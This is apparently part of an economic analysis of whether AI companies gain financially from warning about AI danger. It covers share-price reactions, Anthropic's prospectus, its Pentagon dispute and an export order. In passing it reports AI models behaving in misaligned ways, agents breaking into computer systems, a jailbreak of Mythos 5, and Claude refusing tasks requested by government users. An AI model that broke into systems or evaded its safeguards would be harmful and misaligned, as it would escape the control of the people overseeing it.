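Here β (beta) is how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1 per cent, and α (alpha) is its average daily drift, which is usually close to zero. If the market falls by 1 per cent and a share with a beta of 1.5 falls by 4 per cent, its abnormal return is −2.5 per cent. The economist then checks whether that is large compared with the share's abnormal returns on days without news.

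On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published the essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares then, so there were no share prices to observe for them on the Monday, but the prices of their suppliers and shareholders moved. The table takes closing figures for the indices from RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) and for the two companies from Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). The abnormal returns are rough, because alpha is set to zero and beta to 1.5 in every row instead of being estimated. The market benchmark is the S&P 500, which fell 0.5 per cent, except for SoftBank, where it is the Nikkei 225, which fell 0.8 per cent.

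| | Actual return | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | −0.7% | −5.2% |
| Nvidia | −3% | −0.7% | about −2% |
| SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI | −11% | −1.2% | about −10% |
| Dow Jones US Software Index | +3.3% | −0.7% | +4.0% |

Even with a beta of 3, the semiconductor index would have an abnormal return of about −4.5 per cent, so the general fall in the market can't explain the drop in chip-makers' shares. Other news might explain it. Saudi Arabia had closed an oil pipeline after a drone attack, and Brent crude, the main international oil price, approached $110 a barrel. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5 per cent for the first time since 2023. After a bad inflation report the previous Friday, traders saw an almost 90 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. RTTNews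 attributed the overall market's fall largely to oil.

Most of that news should have affected software companies as well as chip-makers. Higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits, which investors in both kinds of company are paying for. Yet software shares rose. Nishant and Lakshmi (2026), in *AI safety warnings spark tech stock slide*, point out that these shares had suffered from fears that AI would replace the companies' products. The price changes match the expected effects of a slowdown in AI, which would hurt its chip suppliers and help the firms it threatens.

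Some large buyers of chips gained too. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that on Monday morning Alphabet rose by almost 2 per cent, Microsoft by 1.6 per cent and Meta by about 1.4 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns on the ones they had. His explanation doesn't fit Amazon, which owns data centres on a similar scale but fell by about 1.6 per cent.

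SoftBank's fall is the hardest to interpret. The same weekend, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, which would matter to a shareholder hoping to sell some of its stake, regardless of Amodei's essay. Altman gave safety as his reason for the delay, so the two pieces of news are related, but they support different conclusions. If SoftBank fell because investors had to wait longer for their money, the fall reflects the cost of the delay and isn't evidence of whether fear makes AI look valuable.

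In the essay, Amodei warned that AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet within six to 12 months, and he asked the industry to slow down. The request explains the day's prices much better than the danger does, because investors who expected rogue agents to seize the internet would probably not have bought shares in Meta. So the day's trading is evidence that a warning can lower prices across the AI supply chain when investors think it might lead to limits on development. A warning that investors don't expect to lead to limits might raise prices or have no effect.

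Even on the Monday, several investors and analysts doubted that the call to slow development would have much effect. Luria noted that no company had announced a halt to training. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected no "material slowdown". Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, called the warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth, according to The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). Burry was right that growth had slowed, since Blodget's figure for September is only 4 per cent. But the essay would not have hidden this for long, because Anthropic had to give prospective shareholders its results within weeks. They cut their estimates when it did.

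The market as a whole recovered from the fall. On 28 September the Nasdaq Composite closed at 26,820, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026), about 2 per cent above its level before the essay. It had reached a record a week earlier in a rally led by chip-makers, on a day when oil prices and bond yields fell, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). The recovery could mean that investors concluded nobody was going to slow down, or that the other news mattered more than it first seemed.

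None of this measures the effect on Anthropic. Alphabet and Amazon both own large stakes in it, but they are too big for a change in its value to move their share prices much. If the essay had changed Anthropic's value by 10 per cent, a 15 per cent stake would have gained or lost about $14 billion, less than 1 per cent of Alphabet's value.

Contracts linked to Anthropic's future share price may provide better evidence. Traders bought and sold them on a cryptocurrency exchange called Hyperliquid before the offering. Two days before the shares began trading, the contracts were priced near $99, within 2 per cent of the shares' first closing price. If these or similar contracts were already trading in September, someone could look up how their price changed that weekend.

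Researchers have been able to study Anthropic's own shares since 19 November, but they will need several months of prices to estimate the company's beta. On the first day, Amodei promised at the opening-bell ceremony that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, and the shares fell from $111.50 to $97.17 by the close. Researchers can't separate the effect of his speech from ordinary profit-taking using one day's prices and no earlier trading history, especially as the main indices also fell.

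Comparing the prices of Anthropic's bonds and shares offers a further test of how investors interpret a warning. Bondholders receive at most their interest and principal, while shareholders keep everything above that. If a warning makes investors believe that great success and disaster have both become more likely, the shares could rise while the bonds fall. If it makes them believe only that the models are better, both should rise. If it makes them fear regulation, both should fall.

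### Companies with other messages

Comparing companies on the same date could in principle show how much a warning adds to a valuation. Safe Superintelligence looks like the critics' best case. Ilya Sutskever founded it after leaving OpenAI, and its name implies that superintelligence might be unsafe. Investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product, so sales could hardly explain the valuation.

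However, investors have also put billions into companies whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs had no product either when investors reportedly valued it at about $3.5 billion in early 2026. Mistral, a French developer whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has been similarly dismissive, reached a valuation of €11.7 billion in September 2025. Investors in a company without a product are mostly betting on its founders, and Sutskever and LeCun are two of the best-known scientists in the field. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at about nine times as much as AMI Labs. The difference could reflect Safe Superintelligence's message about safety, but LeCun is also betting against the language models that had made other investors rich, and the two valuations are almost a year apart.

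Meta is almost useless as a comparison. It has trained frontier models under leaders who were sceptical of the risk of extinction from AI, but its value comes mainly from advertising, and investors could not buy its AI business separately.

OpenAI is the closest match to Anthropic, and both companies issue warnings, so any difference in price between them has to come from something else. OpenAI recently sold shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That is 25 times the run rate of almost $50 billion that it showed its investors for September, a multiple well above Anthropic's. It is about 18 times the figure of nearly $70 billion, which counts revenue more as Anthropic does. Counting sales through Microsoft's cloud differently therefore changes the multiple by more than a quarter. An effect of warnings would have to be larger than that to show up in a comparison of a few companies, each with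 its own accounts, products and founders.

### Ninety-three pages of risk

Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October, devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, or about 28 per cent. The share was about 15 per cent for SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI and had listed in June, with 38 of more than 250 pages.

These percentages are easy to overinterpret. A later version of Anthropic's prospectus ran to nearly 440 pages, with risk factors still filling 93, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That lowers the share to 21 per cent, although the company was no less worried. Many of the 88 risk factors also concern matters that any business might list, such as keeping staff, protecting data or being sued. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*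 that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

American law encourages companies to describe many risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated or left out something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The damages depend mainly on how far the shares have fallen. If Anthropic's shares halved after a kind of accident that it had failed to mention, the buyers of its $81.3 billion offering could claim about $40 billion. A lawyer could have added a paragraph about that accident in a few hours. If the company describes a danger that never arrives, buyers lose nothing from the description and have no reason to sue over it.

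Warnings also give a company some legal protection, because courts are more forgiving of a forecast that turns out wrong if specific warnings accompanied it. Congress wrote a version of this protection into law in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings. A company going public therefore has to rely on the courts' version, so its lawyers have good reason to make the warnings thorough.

The Securities and Exchange Commission discourages generic risk factors and requires a summary when the section exceeds 15 pages, a length that Anthropic passed six times over. Courts have also let investors sue companies that presented a danger as hypothetical after it had already occurred. This probably explains the wording of Anthropic's first risk factor, that its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in unintended or misaligned ways. Using only "may" after the break-ins of 2026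 would have risked such a lawsuit.

The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that the prospectus deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings because the company discloses risk factors under legal liability to people deciding whether to buy, whereas its previous five years of talking about existential risk had carried little risk for it and had been commercially useful. That is a good reason to believe the company when it admits to a specific failure, such as a model that has already acted without instructions, but a weaker reason to believe its warning of extinction. The liability falls mainly on companies that disclose too little, so a lawyer would include the warning whether the managers thought the chance was one in five or one in 5,000.

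### How the filing treats extinction

The law explains why extinction is mentioned at all, so how much Anthropic emphasized it is more useful evidence. In September, before the company had published anything, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how Anthropic's lawyers would word such a risk. The company later used a conditional sentence, saying that advanced AI systems developed or operated without enough safeguards could pose catastrophic or existential risks, "particularly if such systems were misused, replicated, weaponized" or given a high degree of autonomy.

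Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought this was far too little. He observed that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company mostly treats getting AI to do what people intend as a routine problem. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and it played down how much it would be willing to pay for safety.

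If he is right, the prospectus is hard to reconcile with the idea that warning of danger helps sell shares. Potential buyers read the prospectus, and the law would have protected the company if it had said more. A management that believed investors pay extra for danger could have written more about it. Instead it seems to have included about as much as its lawyers required, which suggests that it expected the subject to put buyers off, or at least not to raise the price.

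Mowshowitz's judgement depends on his own view that the danger is very serious. David Hsu, who teaches management at the Wharton School, read the same filing and was struck by how far it went, telling CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk". A sober prospectus also doesn't prove that Anthropic had never used fear to attract investors. Amodei's essay was only six weeks old and widely known, so the company could have relied on press coverage for the dramatic warnings and used the filing to reassure investors.

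The critics' best evidence comes from the parts of the document that promote the company. The founders' letter to shareholders states that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which presents danger and capability as two results of the same power. Similarly, investors who took the company's warning about self-improving AI seriously were also learning what they might be buying. Among the risk factors, the company warns that such systems could pass hidden flaws on to their successors and advance too quickly for anyone to test them. According to Mowshowitz, it also describes using AI to build better AI as the core of its business plan, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

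But the company could make this pitch without mentioning the danger, and an investor persuaded by its other claims about AI had little to learn from the warning. It cited an estimate that AI would add $22.5 trillion to the world economy by 2031 and suggested that the figure was too low. It also predicted that AI would rapidly transform every sector and have a greater impact than electricity or the internet.

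According to Freedom Bunker, Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the existential passage hours before Anthropic set its price and warned that the offering could threaten Americans' retirement savings and the financial system. Anthropic sold its shares that evening for $5 more than the top of its advertised range, though the passage's effect on demand is unclear.

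## What strategic status brings and what it costs

Investors might pay more for a company that their government can't do without, or less, because a government that depends on a company has a reason to control it. In 2026 the Trump administration treated Anthropic as indispensable and as a threat, at one point doing both within a few days.

### How a company becomes strategic

Securitisation theory, from the study of international relations, explains how an ordinary political question turns into a matter of survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security* (1998). First, a speaker presents an issue as an existential threat to something people value, such as a nation or the environment. An audience must then accept the claim, whether or not the threat is real, before the government takes measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as emergency spending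 or skipping the usual procedures.

Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over the internet is the first step toward exceptional government measures. A company can't declare an emergency, so officials and legislators are the most important audience. The measures could include quick permits for power plants, a ban on selling chips to a rival country, or an order to withdraw a model.

The theory doesn't explain why any one company would benefit. An official who thinks AI is a matter of national survival could support several suppliers, set up a government laboratory or ban AI development. A company gains strategic status only if the official also concludes that the country needs the company's products and can't easily get them elsewhere. That depends mostly on how good the company's models are compared with its competitors'.

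### Extinction and China

Critics often treat warnings of catastrophe and warnings about China as one campaign. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, presents Amodei's talk of extermination and his lobbying for limits on chip exports to China as one effort to rig the industry's rules. Amodei has given critics some reason to link the two by comparing chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a comparison that makes sense only if the technology is dangerous and the buyer is hostile.

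The two messages concern different threats. If AI could kill everyone, an American model is as worrying as a Chinese one, and the natural response is to slow down or supervise every developer. The natural response to the threat of China overtaking the United States is to help American developers go faster.

The AI Now Institute argues that it is the message about China that benefits AI companies. It writes that since the mid-2010s, people acting for the industry have invoked an AI arms race to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, the same argument has been used to justify direct help, including investment, subsidies and export controls that favour the dominant companies. The institute says this language wins the companies government patronage, makes calls for accountability sound like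 a danger to the nation, and helps make the firms too strategically important to fail. Glickman, Kak and Myers West, two of whom run the institute, add that arms-race logic makes any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic.

Companies used the argument while Congress was considering those bills, but that doesn't show that the argument defeated the bills. The change of president in January 2025 is better evidence of the argument's influence. Joe Biden's administration had supported the industry's expansion, with some conditions on safety and security. Trump repealed Biden's main order on AI and made it government policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His administration kept the aim of beating China but dropped many of the conditions.

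Officials could also accept that AI was strategically important while resenting warnings about its harms. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the Trump administration considered private AI development critical to national security, partly because China was catching up. Yet White House staff had come to see Anthropic as an obstacle. It was lobbying against a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and Amodei had annoyed them by predicting that AI would wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, counted Anthropic among the "AI doomers", according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*.

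The message about China also explains the limits on chip exports better than safety warnings do, since they were meant to hold back a rival. An arms race doesn't benefit every American technology company, however. The limits may help Anthropic by slowing Chinese developers, but the AI Now Institute points out that Nvidia and Oracle have lost a huge market because of them.

Neither message explains much of the support for data centres and the electricity they need. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* reports that Texas passed a law in 2015 giving the largest data centres 20 years of tax breaks, and that Ohio granted $2.5 billion in such breaks between 2017 and 2024. Both states started well before ChatGPT, presumably to attract investment. Neither message has protected this support from voter opposition, either. By August 2026, candidates from both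 parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements opposing data centres.

Anthropic has used both messages. Amodei argued in 2025 that authoritarian governments might achieve military dominance through AI, and that the United States should therefore extend its lead. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company's prospectus warns that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster. The AI Now Institute says companies use a similar argument to avoid regulation, though companies also routinely include such warnings in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

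### What the companies have gained

Frontier AI companies have unusual access to heads of government. In September 2025 Trump hosted a White House dinner for friendly technology executives, and Amodei was not there. In late September 2026 Amodei had dinner with the president. By then his warnings had become much more alarming, but investors were also talking about a valuation of $2 trillion, and AI agents had broken into real computer systems. Most presidents would probably meet the head of a company that size, even if he had never warned about extinction.

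Two days after that dinner, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Nvidia's chief executive has ridiculed Amodei's warnings, and Meta has long been sceptical of them, so a company evidently didn't need to warn about AI's dangers to be included. The accord has no legal force and can't exclude a competitor. It could still be valuable to the companies if Congress accepts it as a substitute for a law.

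Defence contracts are a more tangible gain. Anthropic held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In 2025 the Pentagon also gave contracts with the same ceiling to Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the amounts don't reflect how much each company had warned of catastrophe. Several companies relaxed their own rules to win military customers. OpenAI removed a ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in February 2025.

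Government backing for the industry's debts would be worth far more than these contracts. If a company borrowed $100 billion for data centres and a government guarantee lowered its interest rate by two percentage points, it would save $2 billion a year. Anthropic told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue. At its third-quarter rate, that is less than about $680 million a year, before the cost of doing the work.

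So far the companies have only talked about such a guarantee. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make borrowing cheaper. She quickly withdrew the suggestion, and Altman said that OpenAI didn't want government guarantees. Sacks said there would be no bailout, because the country had at least five frontier developers and others would take the place of any that failed. His answer weakens the idea that these firms are too strategic to fail, because a government can regard AI as essential without regarding OpenAI as essential.

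### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's first serious loss of favour came over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, which its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes as mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, after months of negotiations, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

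Hegseth used two laws, with different results. The first narrowly covers sabotage by an adversary. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the designation under that law and Trump's order on 26 March, and struck both down permanently on 27 August. The government's entire technical case was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The memo wrongly assumed that Anthropic could get into its models after the military had installed them, a claim the government later abandoned.

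Lin also noticed a contradiction. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a risk, he had proposed forcing it to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure goods the country needs for its defence, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. If Claude was essential enough to requisition, it was hard to see why the military should also treat it as a risk. Strategic status exposed Anthropic to both the proposed requisition and the risk designation, since a government is more likely to coerce a supplier it can't easily replace.

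On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The designation rests on a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a recent dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. It treated Anthropic's motives as irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

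Hegseth's second designation fits securitisation theory better than most risk warnings do. He presented a company as a threat to the military and cited an "urgent national security interest", which under the 2018 law allowed him to act before hearing the company's reply. The appeals court agreed that the matter was urgent, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

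The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's public statements had played any part. Lin found that they were a "substantial motivating factor", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported more AI regulation. Even on Lin's account, the statements that angered the government were about surveillance and weapons, not human extinction. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a company can lose government favour by setting safety limits, but weak evidence about the effect of risk warnings.

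Risk warnings did enter the case later, on the government's side. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the judges to refuse, using the company's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world as a reason to leave the military free to exclude it. The government also opposed a rehearing, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

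According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said by June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and would no longer depend on a single supplier. The direct cost to Anthropic was small, because losing even every government customer would have cut its revenue by less than 1 per cent.

The company's lawyers nevertheless said that a ban would cost billions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*. That figure isn't absurd, though lawyers seeking an injunction have reason to choose a high one. Hegseth originally directed military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, and many large companies do some work for the military. At May's run rate, losing customers who provided 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue would have cost it more than $2 billion a year. Lin's order of 26 March, four weeks after the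 announcement, kept the broadest version of the ban from taking effect. The surviving designation applies to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers think it will depend on the case whether the designation also covers contractors' general office use.

### The export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order required it to deny access to all foreign nationals, including its own staff abroad, and it switched both models off worldwide. *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that officials were worried about an alleged jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might misuse such models.

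Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only minor weaknesses and that other widely available models had similar ones. In April it had called this family of models too dangerous for general release, and now it was playing down the danger. The two positions are compatible, because better safeguards can make a powerful model safe enough to sell. But officials who had believed the April announcement had good reason to be nervous in June.

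The order also complicates the contrast between the two messages. Fear of foreign rivals usually brings American companies support, but here it led to an order that took an American company's best products off the market. A company that warns its model can break into almost any software is also warning about what China could do with it, even if the company doesn't mention China.

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again from late June, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions altogether, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models.

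Nobody has published the cost of the interruption, but a rough calculation gives its scale. At a run rate of $47 billion, Anthropic was taking in about $129 million a day, or $2.4 billion over the 19 days before it began restoring access. If the two models provided a tenth of its sales and no customer switched to another Claude model, it lost about $245 million in sales. Customers could switch to its other models, which stayed available, so the loss for a given share of sales would have been smaller. Anthropic's run rate was still $34 billion higher by the end of October.

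The precedent may cost more. This was the first major case of the United States applying export law to AI models instead of chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, which at first went only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". If a new model earns most of its money in the months before competitors match it, even a short delay at each release could be expensive.

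### Inquiries, bans and public ownership

In late September 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic. The inquiry was still open in October. It covers the whole industry, so it doesn't put Anthropic at a disadvantage to OpenAI. The companies have to pay legal fees and spend managers' time on it, which is a small burden for firms of this size unless the inquiry ends in restrictions on how they do business.

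Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some investors feared a public stake. Such a stake could be far more expensive for shareholders, depending on the price the government paid. If it paid the market price for new shares, existing shareholders would lose nothing, because they would own a smaller part of a richer company. If Anthropic had to give away new shares amounting to 10 per cent of the company, existing shareholders would lose about $150 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

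In a recent precedent, the US government took almost 10 per cent of the chip-maker Intel in August 2025, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. The government asked for this stake even though Intel had never warned that its processors could cause a catastrophe. Intel had strategic status because it was one of the few companies able to make advanced chips in the United States.

Fear of catastrophe has mattered more in proposals for bans. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would forbid companies to deploy the most advanced models unless they join a government testing programme. The programme would test for dangers such as loss of control and prepare options for Congress to manage superintelligence, including nationalisation. A legislator worried only about losing to China would have little reason to write such a bill.

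### Whether the status pays

Anthropic probably has little to gain from government business and could lose a lot. More than 99 per cent of its revenue comes from elsewhere, and it warned in its prospectus that government action could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners and investors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). SpaceX gave a similar warning when it listed, but its reason was that good relations with government agencies are critical to its business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* notes that Anthropic's warning went further by including customers who have nothing to do with the government.

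The risk of these losses doesn't seem to have kept investors away. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May, while the company was in court with the Pentagon. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that the military's ban may have repelled some investors and attracted others. But Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its valuation, so investors paid less per dollar of revenue, which could reflect political risk as well as slower expected growth.

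The balance is probably better for companies that depend more on the state. A developer building its own data centres benefits from anything that makes power plants, permits or loans cheaper, and a firm that accepts the Pentagon's terms avoids the kind of dispute Anthropic had. On present evidence, strategic status modestly raises expected profits for a company that accepts those terms and has a lot to build. It may well have lowered Anthropic's expected profits in 2026, though by much less than sales growth raised them.

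Safety warnings probably account for only a small part of the companies' strategic status. Companies that warned often and companies that mocked the warnings have had similar access, and many people in Washington already accepted the arms-race argument before most legislators had heard of Anthropic. Mythos is the hardest case to judge, because Anthropic announced the model's abilities and its dangers in the same statement. By August the government was discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, even as it defended the claim that Anthropic was a security risk. The warning may have got officials to pay attention sooner, but they would have learned much the same thing within weeks from tests by AISI and others.

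Warnings seem to have had more influence on the kind of attention the companies receive. Officials who believe a model is powerful want to use it, and those who also believe it is dangerous want a say in who else can use it. In its contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without the company's limits, which suggests that it valued the model's abilities and saw the company's caution as a defect.

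## Safety rules as barriers to competitors

A government that fears a technology may restrict it, and the restriction can help an established company if it hurts competitors more. Economists explained how this happens decades before anyone asked a legislature to regulate frontier AI, and their work shows what evidence the critics need.

### How an industry can gain from its own regulation

George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A company that stands to gain $50 million from a rule will pay lobbyists to get it, while customers who would each lose a dollar have little reason to organise. Stigler thought that established companies especially wanted control over who could enter their industry. He noted that the board regulating American airlines had not let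 in a new major carrier since 1938. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* presents Stigler's argument as an answer to Donald Trump, who asked in September 2026, while AI companies were calling for a slowdown, when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes Stigler's sentence, adds that capture doesn't make all regulation useless or harmful. It describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

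The bootleggers and Baptists that Marc Andreessen invoked come from a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle's example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. The ban freed bootleggers from legal competition one day a week and gave politicians a moral argument they could repeat in public. Andreessen gave the two roles to different people, but one company can play both if it believes its warnings and also profits from the rules.

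A company may even welcome a rule that raises its own costs, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained the same year in "Raising Rivals' Costs". Suppose a company sells a service for $10 that costs it $8 to provide. A new rule adds 50 cents to its costs and $1.50 to those of its smaller competitors, which raise their prices. If the market price rises to $11, the company's profit on each sale goes from $2 to $2.50. If the price rises by only 30 cents, its profit falls to $1.80. The company gains only if the rule raises the price by more than the company's costs, and if the company doesn't lose too many customers.

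### A fixed cost and an exemption

A company's size matters most when compliance costs every company the same amount. In the following invented example, a law requires each AI developer to spend $20 million a year on audits. The last column shows the effect of exempting companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
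|---|---|---|
| $100m | 20% | 0% |
| $500m | 4% | 4% |
| $2bn | 1% | 1% |
| $60bn | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The exemption spares the smallest company but leaves the heaviest burden on challengers just above the threshold. For a company with $500 million in revenue and a 10 per cent profit margin, the audits would cost $20 million of its $50 million profit. It would need $700 million in revenue to earn as much as it did just below the threshold, so it might delay a product or split off a business to stay exempt. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

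The example assumes that audits are a large part of the cost of competing, which is probably not true for a company that already spends billions of dollars on training a frontier model.

### What Amodei asked for

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, preceded the fall in chip-makers' shares. It proposed three steps, which he later summarised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). First, frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same sort of access as employees. Second, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

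Anthropic's CEO published a more detailed proposal on 30 November. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that Democrats were about to take control of Congress, which made a federal law more likely. Under the proposal, companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally, and the government could block models that failed independent safety tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also proposed safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor.

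The waiting period could hurt the leading company more than its competitors. Anthropic already keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose Congress adopted the same definition with a 90-day wait. If a competitor finished an equally good model 90 days after the leader, that model would not advance the frontier, so the competitor could use it in that research immediately. The leader would lose its head start because both companies would start using their models on the same day.

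A government power to block models is more worrying for newcomers. Officials would have to decide which tests count and how much evidence is enough, and they would probably learn from the companies that already had evaluators and lawyers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, complained that incumbents would write the rules and shut others out. He also noted that Amodei, who says much about aligning AI, doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could shut it down. Argil would probably escape rules aimed only at frontier developers, but it might have to deal with those officials if it ever became a frontier developer itself.

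### "Go ahead"

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged, from long experience with corporate spin, that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

Sacks's reply to the September essay was harder to dismiss. Townhall (2026) reported that he told Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying they had a duopoly on the most capable models and needed nobody's permission. He added that slowing down was good business anyway, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could expose them to enormous lawsuits. He wrote that demanding their preferred regulation first would look like blackmail.

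A company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November when it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. But a delay by one company postpones a dangerous capability only until its nearest competitor develops it. Suppose Anthropic would develop the capability in January, OpenAI in March, and a third company in June. If Anthropic stopped for a year, the capability would arrive two months later. If OpenAI stopped too, it would arrive five months later.

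Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei estimates the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and ahead of Chinese developers by no more than six months to a year. On these figures, even a complete halt by every American company might gain less than a year without China's cooperation. This is a good argument for his third step, and it gives little reason to expect much from the second alone.

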